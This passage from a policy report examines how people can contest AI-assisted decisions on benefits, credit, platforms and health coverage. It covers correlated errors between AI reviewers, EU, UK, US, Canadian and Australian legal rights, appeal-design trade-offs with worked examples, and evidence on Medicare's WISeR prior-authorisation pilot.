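A system can also agree with a reviewer and be wrong. Senior reviewers often reach a different answer because they check something new, not because they reason better about the same file. They made an average of 4.9 checks in the cases they overturned and 2.0 in the others. The system couldn't do some of these checks because they required internal tools or a physical inspection of stock.

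The system's requests for evidence may therefore be its most useful part. One seller, accused of selling out-of-date food, needed three rounds of appeal over 107 days and added new documents along the way. A program that named the missing documents at the start might have saved much of that time. A benefit agency could similarly use a program to tell the warehouse worker with the bad back that her file has no recent scan, and leave the decision to a person.

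### When the second model repeats the first one's mistakes

If software decides both the original case and the appeal, both decisions may be wrong for the same people. This is called correlated error. It can happen because the two models learned from the same past decisions, because they use the same underlying language model, or because the same fact is missing from the file.

Suppose a model decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. A second model rechecks them all and is also right 95 percent of the time.

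| | Mistakes are unrelated | Second model learned from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| First model's mistakes that the second repeats | 25 | 400 |
| First model's mistakes that the second catches | 475 | 100 |

The 400 is invented, and the real number could be higher or lower. The second model is 95 percent accurate in both columns, so an agency can learn almost nothing from its overall accuracy about its value on appeal. The agency needs to know how many of the first model's mistakes the second model catches. To find out, skilled people would have to redo a random sample of decisions, with better evidence than either model had, and then run the second model on the cases the first model got wrong.

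Buying the second model from another company may help, but not if both companies trained their models on the agency's old decisions. The marketplace system has a similar problem because it learns from senior reviewers' corrections. It would probably copy any mistake those reviewers make regularly, and its agreement score would still be excellent.

Correlated error is also unfair to an appellant who takes her case to the next level. A judge there could be more sceptical of her case because two reviews have gone against her, even though the second added very little to the first.

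### Equal access or a flood?

In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) calls the right to free or nearly free independent review revolutionary. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, which platforms pay to hear disputes. In his view, cheap appeals let ordinary people challenge decisions, which only persistent or well-advised people did before. Sullivan and colleagues reply that a badly designed system wastes time and resources and may even restrict users' rights.

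Much of this disagreement depends on how strong the extra appeals would be. In the Medicare Advantage example, a 40 percent appeal rate would bring 1.17 million more appeals a year. If these succeeded as often as today's appeals, insurers would reverse about 940,000 more denials. Insurers would then have caused most of the increase themselves, and could reduce it by denying fewer requests.

But the extra appeals might resemble the denials that nobody appeals now. In the federal inspectors' 2019 sample, roughly 11 percent of those denials were wrong. At that rate, the extra appeals would include about 130,000 wrongful denials and more than a million correct ones, so reviewers would read about nine files for each mistake they fixed. That could still be worthwhile for a refused cancer scan, but it would be much harder to justify for a deleted comment.

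The true figure probably lies between these two, because people have some idea of whether their case is good, and a well-designed tool could show them when it isn't. It is less certain that making appeals easier to draft would make access more equal, since the Dallas chatbot helped less-advantaged households less than others. If hopeless appeals also lengthen the queue, the delay will most harm patients who can't pay for treatment themselves while they wait.

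## What rights to contest does the law give?

The Digital Services Act lets platform users complain for free, have staff check the decision, and take the dispute to an independent body. People refused a loan, a job or a benefit because of software often have weaker rights. A complete right to contest would have five parts: notice that software was involved, reasons for the decision, review by a person, an independent forum, and a remedy. Most laws on automated decisions leave out at least one of these, and several don't apply if a person was involved in the decision.

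### How much human involvement removes the right?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

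Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency can argue that it doesn't apply if an official approves a program's recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank refused the loan. SCHUFA said the bank had made the decision, but the bank couldn't explain the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less clear how this applies to an agency that both calculates the score and decides the claim.

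In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". When judging this, organisations must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets organisations automate most decisions if they provide safeguards, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

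California's privacy regulator has a more specific test for human involvement. Its rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses must follow them from 1 January 2027. A review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer can interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Someone who spends 1.2 seconds on a file would be very unlikely to meet these requirements.

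Colorado, Canada and Australia also cover software that only influences a decision. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's 2024 AI law, applies if a score or recommendation is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make a decision or help an official make one. *Contestability*, the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for Australian government agencies, covers any action that AI "materially influenced", including one where a person considered the AI system's recommendation. This wider approach is better for claimants, who can't see how carefully an official read their file.

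Colorado's exemptions remove some of that advantage. The law exempts administrative routing, some fraud prevention technology, tools that only summarise or draft material for human review, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A claimant whom a model keeps off a fast track would probably have no rights under the law. A state might also claim an exemption for a fraud system like Michigan's MiDAS or a budget spreadsheet like Idaho's.

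### Notice

People are unlikely to use a right that depends on software being involved in a decision if they don't know that it was. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions that fall under Article 22. In Colorado, a company must give notice before it uses the software, but a prominent link near an application form is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days.

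France has a stronger penalty for silence. Comparative case studies published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law* in 2026 help show the difference. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, and specialists in other legal systems analyse the same hypothetical refusal. Mrs Ratatouille, a restaurant owner, applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The website blocks her application and shows a message that she isn't eligible, with no reason given. An official then tells her that the block is a formal refusal.

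Maximilien Lanna explains that French agencies must say when they base a decision on an algorithm. Since July 2020, a decision without that statement has been void, so Mrs Ratatouille could have her refusal annulled for that reason alone. This penalty gives agencies a good reason to include the statement. But the annulment wouldn't establish that she qualifies, and the agency could presumably refuse her again with the statement included.

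Australia's guidance says only that agencies "should" notify people. In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. It does not separately require agencies to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them, although the 2024 guidance it replaced did.

### Reasons

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to a concise, understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

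The ruling also requires a company that claims a trade secret to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Under Colorado's law, the company can decide on its own to withhold a trade secret and need only tell the consumer that it has done so.

Colorado's new law also requires less explanation than the one it replaced, which would have made companies give the principal reasons for a decision. Under the new law, companies must disclose the software's role, and on request its name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The warehouse worker could learn that version 3 of a program had used her employment records without learning that her claim failed because of someone else's wages. She could ask for her data and correct the wages, but the law doesn't expressly require anyone to run the program again. The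 law also doesn't require companies to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

French agencies have to tell a person who asks much more, including how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, and the factors and weights applied to their case. Lanna concludes that if an agency can't explain a machine learning system, it can use the system only to support a human decision.

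Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the final decision. They can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. But the article covers only certain "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public assistance. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law in the case studies, thinks Mrs Ratatouille's bonus would fall outside that category.

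The timing is a bigger problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, did not change Article 86 but postponed the rules that define these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The right formally took effect in August 2026, but it probably applies to few systems so far. The Act generally covers systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2 August 2030, so a benefit claimant may have to wait until then to use the right.

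### Human review

The GDPR lets a person obtain human intervention but doesn't specify what evidence the reviewer should consider or what would justify changing the decision. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is much better. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's answer. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output.

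However, companies have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law doesn't define. If a careful review costs $60 and the dispute is over $50, a company has an obvious argument for refusing. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the right to review by 1 January 2027, and those rules could limit that argument.

In California, people can normally opt out of automated decisions, but a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The reviewer must consider any information the person appealing sends. This arrangement may suit someone who wants a quick answer and expects to be approved. It also costs the business little, because few people appeal. If software refuses 10,000 people and 1 percent appeal, reviewers see 100 cases, and the other 9,900 people have lost the chance to have a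 human decide from the start.

Canada's directive relies more on human involvement in the first decision. Federal agencies rate each system on a four-level scale of impact, and a person must make the final decision at the top two levels, while software can decide alone at the lower levels. The directive also requires agencies to tell people how to challenge a decision through existing appeal routes, but it doesn't create a new route for AI.

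The US memo tells agencies to provide timely human review and a chance to appeal the effects of high-impact AI "when appropriate". Such a memo doesn't normally create a right that a claimant can enforce in court. The Constitution's due process clause protects claimants more firmly. *Challenging the Machine* points out that the clause requires a way to contest many kinds of government decision.

### An independent forum and a remedy

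Under the GDPR, a person can complain to a data protection regulator, go to court and claim compensation. But even if the regulator finds that an automated decision to refuse a disability benefit was unlawful, it can't normally award the benefit. To get it, the person has to appeal the refusal in the ordinary way.

Mrs Ratatouille's case suggests that this older law often works well. In Austria, an administrative court would examine why the website blocked her, gather more facts if necessary, and decide for itself whether she should get the bonus. In China, she could go to a higher agency or a court, and also demand an explanation under the country's data protection law. In Estonian court cases about permission to cut down forests, campaigners argued that AI had made decisions that required human discretion. The courts said an authority remains responsible for a decision that software proposes,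 though they found that the forestry authority hadn't used AI.

None of these three answers depends on whether the program uses machine learning, but Parona thinks that could affect the remedy in the EU's own courts. If the program applies fixed rules, judges can work out which requirement the program marked as unmet, decide whether she met it, and possibly order payment. This would be harder with a machine-learning model.

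According to the German analysis, an objection is admissible only against an "administrative act", meaning a binding decision on someone's rights. The statement "You are not eligible for the bonus" could be read as information rather than a decision, so the person who receives it may not know whether there is anything to appeal.

These are scholars' readings of a hypothetical case, so they describe which remedies exist rather than how easily people can get them. A court that can rehear every fact is little help to someone who can't afford a lawyer or can't wait for a ruling.

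Colorado's law gives people no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. People keep their existing rights under other laws, including those against discrimination. The law also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. A patient in a dispute like the one over nH Predict would therefore get almost no protection from it.

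Australia's guidance says the use of AI shouldn't reduce anyone's ordinary right to a review. It also tells agencies to make sure someone on their staff can answer a court's questions about what the AI system did. In 2023, the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended legislation on automated decisions, and the Digital Transformation Agency says the legislative framework is still being developed.

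### Procedure without a standard

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, two American law professors, classify rights to contest by asking two questions. Does the law spell out the procedure in advance, or set a general standard for someone to interpret later? And does it mainly provide a procedure, or also a substantive right that helps decide who should win? Their four main examples fit the possible combinations roughly like this:

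| | Mainly a procedure | Also a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules | US copyright takedown notices | US credit card billing disputes |
| General standard | GDPR Article 22 | The EU "right to be forgotten" |

US law gives credit card customers a strong right to dispute billing errors. It lists the kinds of error they can dispute and gives them 60 days to write to the card company. The company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, and can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. Australians who received Robodebt notices would have been much better off with similar protection.

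Nearly all the newer AI laws fall in the procedural column. The UK's Act, like the GDPR, sets general duties to inform people, hear their side, provide human intervention and let them contest the decision. Australia's guidance is similarly general. Canada's directive is more detailed because its duties depend on a system's impact level, and California's rules are also fairly detailed. Colorado sets a precise deadline for disclosure and carefully defines review, but the words "commercially reasonable" make the right to that review a loose standard. Article 86 of the AI Act barely belongs in the table, since it provides an explanation but no procedure for changing the decision.

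None of these laws sets a general standard for when an AI-mediated decision is wrong. That matters less for public benefits, because benefit rules define who qualifies and a tribunal can apply them. A private lender usually has much more freedom to refuse a customer. A trained reviewer could read the whole file, agree that the customer would probably repay, and still uphold the refusal because it followed company policy.

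In the legal disputes that Stewart analysed, people who had evidence of how a system had behaved still needed a legal rule that made the behaviour unlawful. A better right to an explanation doesn't supply that rule.

### One refused benefit in three places

Suppose a public agency uses a program to score claims for a disability benefit. The program gives a claimant 41, below the cut-off of 50, and recommends refusal. An official opens the claimant's medical file for two minutes and agrees. The agency has used the program since 2025 without significant changes.

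| | Where her AI-specific right may fail | What she still has |
|---|---|---|
| An EU country | Article 22 may not apply because an official took part; Article 86 may not bind the agency until August 2030 | The country's ordinary benefit appeal |
| United Kingdom | The agency may say that two minutes was "meaningful human involvement" | An internal review, then an independent tribunal |
| Colorado | The duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency | The programme's own hearing and constitutional due process |

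In the EU country, the SCHUFA ruling gives her a good argument if officials nearly always follow the score. But she would need to know how often they do, and the agency has those records. In the UK, her health data would trigger the tighter limits, but only if the decision counts as solely automated. Her case under both laws therefore depends on what the official did in those two minutes, which she can't easily find out.

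Colorado's law avoids this problem because a recommendation that affects the outcome is enough. But it is unclear who has to obey the law. It covers decisions about public benefits, yet a benefit agency isn't obviously "doing business". A private contractor running the system for the state might be easier to bring within the law. The EU's AI Act is clearer because its definition of a deployer includes public authorities, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text.

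She can appeal the refusal in all three places, so she has a remedy despite the gap. But she might go through the whole appeal without learning that a program scored her.

### The proposed change to Article 22

In another part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR to say that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted the change clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

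The Council, which represents the member states, has been more cautious. Its first draft seemed to drop the change to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restated the right not to be subject to such decisions. But it also said that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could still rely on the contract exception. A person refused a loan would have less ground to object to the automation itself, so she would depend more on the right to contest.

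Germany and Poland led a group of countries that blocked the draft in June, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reports. The Council of the EU agreed on a position on 21 October, according to its announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Until the Council and Parliament agree, Article 22 remains the law.

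### How often do people use these rights?

There is little good evidence on how often people contest decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, or how often they succeed. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how many decisions change as a result, so neither rate can be worked out from public reports. The Digital Services Act does require platforms to publish how many complaints they receive under it.

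Courts and regulators have enforced these rules in individual cases, though a few well-known cases can't show whether most companies comply. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that Uber had shut drivers out of its app through automated decisions, with human involvement that was little more than symbolic. That ruling is especially useful for people who suspect that nobody really read their file. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection regulator fined a finance company €492,000 for not properly explaining automated refusals of credit cards.

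From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how many companies it gave time to fix a violation. The reports don't have to include how many people asked for a review, how many got one, or how many won.

Legislators set aside only $46,190 for enforcement in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. If that person works about 700 hours a year on the law and each complaint takes 10 hours, they can handle 70 complaints, provided they spend no time writing rules. The attorney general can use other staff, but a person whose request for review goes unanswered cannot sue under this law herself. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could also delay the law beyond 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute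 Focused on Transparency* (2026).

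## How should appeals and error correction be designed?

The law usually sets only minimum standards, so the agencies, insurers and platforms that use AI have to design much of the appeal process. They have to decide who can start a review, whether the original decision takes effect in the meantime, who has to prove what, who does the review, what a successful appellant gets, and how the result reaches the software or rule that caused the mistake. Every option has drawbacks, and an arrangement that works well for deleted comments could fail badly for disabled people's home care.

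### Two sets of proposals

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) draws on Australian administrative law, which lets people challenge government decisions. It turns each of seven features of that law into questions for people who design algorithmic systems. For example, internal review is usually the first step in Australia, so a designer should ask who will do the review and, if it is another algorithm, whether it would simply repeat the first decision.

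Officials should also warn a person about a likely refusal and let her respond first. This could be an easy way to catch data errors. For example, a claimant who sees before the decision that her record lists $41,000 in wages for last year can reply that she never had that job.

Lyons and colleagues call their method informal. They chose the features using the lead author's legal training and government experience, then brainstormed the questions. They also warn that individual reviews may miss systemic errors, which audits are better at finding. Robodebt supports the warning, because Australia formally had most of these features and the scheme still ran for more than four years.

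Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, focus more on what happens before anyone appeals. Their 17 recommendations came from a January 2024 workshop with US officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. Under the recommendations, an agency should tell the public before it adopts a system, test the appeal process on real cases, and keep an "off-ramp", a way to stop using the software if people can't challenge it effectively. Contractors shouldn't be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. According to *Challenging the Machine*, some of the most compelling contributions came from lawyers whose clients were fighting automated decisions.

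Neither group reports a trial of its proposals. Some evidence supports individual parts, but it is very uneven. The table shows how the choices might work for two very different decisions.

| Choice | A platform deletes a comment | A state cuts a disabled person's home care |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review? | The user | The person, with an automatic check of every large cut |
| Does the decision take effect at once? | Yes | Not until someone has reviewed it |
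| Who has to prove what? | The user explains the context | The state shows what has changed since her last assessment |
| Who reviews? | The platform's staff, then an outside body | An assessor who meets her, then an independent judge |
| What does the winner get? | The comment back | Her hours back, and payment for care she bought herself |
| What happens to the finding? | The platform counts reversals under each rule | The state looks for everyone else with the same error |

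### Who starts a review?

Waiting for people to appeal is cheap and brings in new evidence, but it misses everyone who stays silent.

An automatic trigger sends a case to a reviewer when it meets some condition, such as a cut of more than 20 percent. The nearest real example is the automatic external review in Medicare Advantage, but the evidence that it makes insurers more careful is only suggestive. Staff who know the threshold may start making cuts of 19 percent to avoid review.

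An auditor can choose cases without waiting for a complaint or a trigger. Auditing is the only one of the three methods that has been studied in a large natural experiment. The veterans' programme in that experiment failed, apparently because its reviewers were too lenient.

Automatic review makes most sense where harm is severe and hard to undo, and such cases are few. A state that makes 20,000 care decisions a year could probably review its 500 largest cuts to care. This follows Mashaw's reasoning that the worst errors deserve the most effort. A platform that makes millions of small decisions would do better to rely on complaints and reviews of a random sample.

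### Should the decision take effect during the appeal?

Suppose 100 people appeal against losing a benefit of $1,000 a month. Their appeals take six months, and 30 of them win. If payments continue in the meantime, the agency overpays the 70 who lose by $420,000. If it later recovers half of that, the cost is $210,000, or $7,000 for each person who wins.

The winners would have received back payment anyway. So continuing the payments is worthwhile if six months without the money would do each of them more than $7,000 of additional harm. An eviction could easily cost that much, but a short gap in a small supplement probably wouldn't. (This treats overpayments as a pure loss, which is harsh, since the money goes to people who may badly need it.)

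Continued payments also give people with weak cases a reason to appeal. Social Security's 10-day deadline for keeping payments limits this, but it excludes people who are ill or slow to open their post.

The evidence comes mostly from the scandals in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, and no experiment compared those agencies with similar ones that delayed collection. Still, delaying collection seems the better default for an old debt, because the agency loses little by getting the money a few months later.

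A first-time applicant has no payments to continue, so the closest equivalent is a fast decision or a temporary award while she waits.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. If an agency wants to take something away or accuse someone of fraud, it should have to prove its case, because it makes the claim and holds the data behind it. Someone applying for a benefit usually knows more about her own condition than the agency does, so it is reasonable to ask her for evidence as long as she gets help collecting it. Nobody seems to have tested how many errors a different burden of proof would have prevented in the three scandals.

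Landau and colleagues also say that the agency should keep records of each version of its software so that it can reproduce the original decision. Otherwise, if the agency has updated the model since then, a new result might reflect the update rather than the person's new evidence. It would be fair for an agency that can't reproduce a decision to lose the appeal, at least when the decision takes something away from the person.

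She should also be able to raise facts that the software ignored. For example, if the law covers any "medically necessary" care, the program's checklist shouldn't be the only way to show necessity.

### Who reviews, and what can they order?

Good experimental evidence supports hiding the AI system's recommendation from reviewers at first, but there is less evidence on whether reviewers should work for the organisation that made the decision. Outsiders have less reason to protect the original decision but cost more. An organisation could let its own staff decide small disputes and pay outsiders to check a sample, but an outsider should decide any case involving a large cut in care.

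Reviewers also need enough power to fix the errors they find. Lyons and colleagues distinguish between merits review in Australia, where a tribunal can make a new decision, and judicial review, where a court can usually only order the agency to decide again. Sending a case back makes sense if the agency has to collect more facts. But if the reviewer already knows the correct decision, sending the case back adds months of waiting, and the same software may repeat the mistake.

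### How does a finding reach the rule?

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flaw in the system. A low rate, however, is very weak evidence that the system works well.

Monitoring is more useful if reviewers record a specific reason for each reversal. Suppose they normally reverse two denials a month because of mismatched wages. If those reversals are independent of each other, seven or more in a month would happen by chance about once in 18 years. An agency could treat seven as a trigger, after which it would have, say, 60 days to find out whether a fault exists and reopen the affected cases. If it disagreed with the reviewers about the law, it would have to ask a court for a binding ruling.

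A rule like this might have forced the Australian government to act on income averaging much sooner. It would also produce false alarms. With 100 recorded reasons that each average two reversals a month, chance alone would trigger the rule about every two months. That many false alarms would be tolerable for disability benefits, where one fault can leave thousands of people without income, but a platform might set a higher threshold. The idea is untested, and the effect of its closest precedent, Social Security's heat maps, is hard to isolate because they came with other changes.

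When an agency can't fix the fault quickly, it becomes important to have a way to stop using the software. This works only if the agency has kept enough trained staff to decide cases without it.

### Where should 1,300 reviews go?

The following invented example compares what appeals, random checks and targeted checks can do. An agency issues 20,000 denials, of which 3,000 are wrong. People appeal 15 percent of the wrong denials and 5 percent of the correct ones, so the agency receives 450 appeals of wrong denials and 850 of correct ones, or 1,300 in total. Reviewers catch 80 percent of the wrong denials they review and never reverse a correct one.

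The agency could also review 1,300 denials, chosen either at random or because it has reason to suspect they are wrong. Suppose 40 percent of the suspected denials are wrong.

| 1,300 reviews of | Wrong denials among them | Errors corrected | Share of all 3,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 450 | 360 | 12% |
| Random denials | 195 | 156 | 5% |
| Suspected denials | 520 | 416 | 14% |

Appeals correct more than twice as many errors as random checks because people with wrongful denials are three times as likely to appeal. But they leave 88 percent of errors uncorrected. Of the 1,300 appeals, 360 (28 percent) succeed, although only 15 percent of all denials are wrong.

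The ranking depends on the assumptions:

| What changes | Appeals correct | Random checks correct | Targeted checks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 | 156 | 416 |
| Reviewers catch only half of the errors | 225 | 98 | 260 |
| Only 25% of suspected denials are wrong | 360 | 156 | 260 |
| Right and wrong denials are equally likely to be appealed | 156 | 156 | 416 |
| People appeal 30% of wrong denials, and each method gets 1,750 reviews | 720 | 210 | 560 |

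In the original example, targeted checks beat appeals only if more than about 35 percent of the suspected denials are wrong. An agency that doesn't yet know where its errors are will find it hard to reach that rate. If it learns only from past appeals, it will also keep overlooking the kinds of error that people don't appeal.

In the last row, the reversal rate rises to 41 percent, perhaps because a clearer notice persuaded more people with good cases to appeal. An official who treated that rise as bad news might want to make the notice less clear.

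If reviewers also reversed 5 percent of correct denials, they would wrongly grant about 43 of the appealed cases, 55 of the random cases and 39 of the suspected ones.

The largest gains come from finding a cause shared by many errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 3,000 errors come from one software fault, and the people affected appeal as often as others who were wrongly denied. Then 150 of them appeal and 120 win. If someone notices the pattern and the agency corrects the other 880 cases, the number of corrected errors rises from 360 to 1,240, or 41 percent of all errors.

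But people may not be able to see the fault, for example when their file contains someone else's wages. If only 1 percent of the people affected appeal, reviewers reverse eight of those cases, and the pattern is easy to miss. A random sample of 300 denials would contain about 15 cases with the fault, whether or not anyone had complained. It would also let the agency estimate its overall error rate, though the estimate would be somewhat low because reviewers miss a fifth of the errors.

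The agency has to hear appeals, so it can only choose how to use any additional reviews. It should first check a few hundred random denials and approvals, then target any faults it finds.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a good test of these choices because the US government designed it recently and could have designed it differently. It brings AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare, which has rarely used prior authorisation. According to KFF, doctors and hospitals made about two requests per 100 people in traditional Medicare in 2024, compared with about 170 per 100 in Medicare Advantage.

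The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is expected to run until the end of 2031. One private company handles each state. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for chronic wounds, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

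CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the process:

1. A doctor asks the company to approve a treatment. The company should answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient.
2. Software helps check the request against Medicare's coverage rules. A clinician must review the request before the company can refuse it on medical grounds.
3. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, with more evidence. She can also ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.
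4. To make a formal appeal, the doctor has to treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and have the claim denied. The ordinary Medicare appeals process then applies.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Unlimited resubmission helps when a document is missing, but each new request goes back to the company that refused the first. Independent review is available only after treatment, so a patient whose doctor won't operate without a promise of payment may never get it. Patients in Medicare Advantage, by contrast, can appeal a refusal before treatment.

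### How the companies earn money

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Let *B* be the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region, *d* the share of such claims that Medicare was already denying as medically unnecessary in 2025, and *q* a multiplier for the quality of the company's work. The payment for a refusal is

0.25 × *B*(1 − *d*) × *q*

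If *B* is $2,000 and *d* is 10 percent, a company with a top quality score earns $450. One with the worst score earns $405, because *q* can't fall below 0.9. Neither company earns anything for an approval.

A company loses the payment if the doctor wins an appeal or successfully resubmits the request within 120 days. CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that this rule, the clinician's review and CMS's own audits discourage improper refusals. It adds that a company has a reason to get the first answer right because it gets only one payment per patient for a service and must cover the cost of every resubmission.

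That is a reasonable argument if doctors challenge most wrongful refusals. Otherwise, the company keeps most of the money. Let *P* be the payment, *s* the chance that someone overturns a wrongful refusal, and *L* an extra penalty when that happens. A wrongful refusal earns the company nothing on average if

*L* = *P*(1 − *s*)/*s*

At the 12 percent correction rate in the worked example, the penalty would need to be about $3,300 for a $450 payment. If doctors overturned half of the wrongful refusals, a $450 penalty would be enough. WISeR's payment formula includes no such penalty, although CMS can withhold payments or remove a company for poor performance.

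CMS could instead pay a flat fee for each review. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, Hanson says in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. A flat fee would remove the reward for denials, but it would also give companies less reason to look hard for waste.

### Denials and delays

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records in March 2026. The roughly 1,000 pages it released in September include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports a total of 5,944 refusals by two companies, based on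 records released in the same lawsuit. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how many refusals were wrong.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that more than 800 further pages followed in October. Hanson describes letters among those pages in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Zyter, in Arizona, hadn't sent any. CMS told Virtix that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters and that the company's pattern of denials raised questions. A doctor who gets a blank letter doesn't know what to add to a resubmission, so unlimited resubmission is of little use to her.

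Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed schedule and technical faults that it said hadn't affected clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS noticed problems and demanded changes within weeks, much faster than the Australian or Dutch authorities did. As Hanson points out, they don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

Evidence on delays is mixed. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, according to Hanson. RISE Health's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays* gives average response times of 15 to 20 days at the University of Washington's medical system. But Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports its average fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days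 by the eleventh week. All three accounts could be true if the hospitals' figures included the slow early weeks, or the whole time until they could schedule treatment, including resubmissions.

Some refusals look like simple misreadings. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but that Humata Health, the company for Oklahoma, refused the surgery because of numbness. Doctors suspect that AI is making such errors. Jeremy Friese, who runs Humata, said he hadn't heard of any AI hallucinations. A person could quickly settle that case by reading Webb's file, but finding out whether the software misreads other files would require an audit.

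### What CMS could change

CMS has a real problem with wasteful spending. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 percent in two years, and federal inspectors raised concerns about fraud. Medicare also spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare’s new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*. Wrongful approvals can also harm patients, since unnecessary spinal surgery can injure them.

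However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the covered services. Reviewing back injections therefore probably saves much less money than reviewing skin substitutes, and patients wait in pain during the review. CMS could have started with skin substitutes alone.

CMS also rushed the launch, starting the pilot about six months after announcing it. A month before the start, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, according to EFF. Landau and colleagues had recommended testing on real cases before launch and ensuring that nobody in a test ended up worse off than under the old system. Innovaccer said it would approve every request until its software was ready. That may have let some wasteful treatment through, but it was better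 for patients than a backlog.

CMS could make this a general rule and approve a request automatically if the company misses its deadline. The rule would suit injections better than spinal surgery, because a few unnecessary injections do limited harm. Overdue requests for surgery could instead go straight to an independent doctor.

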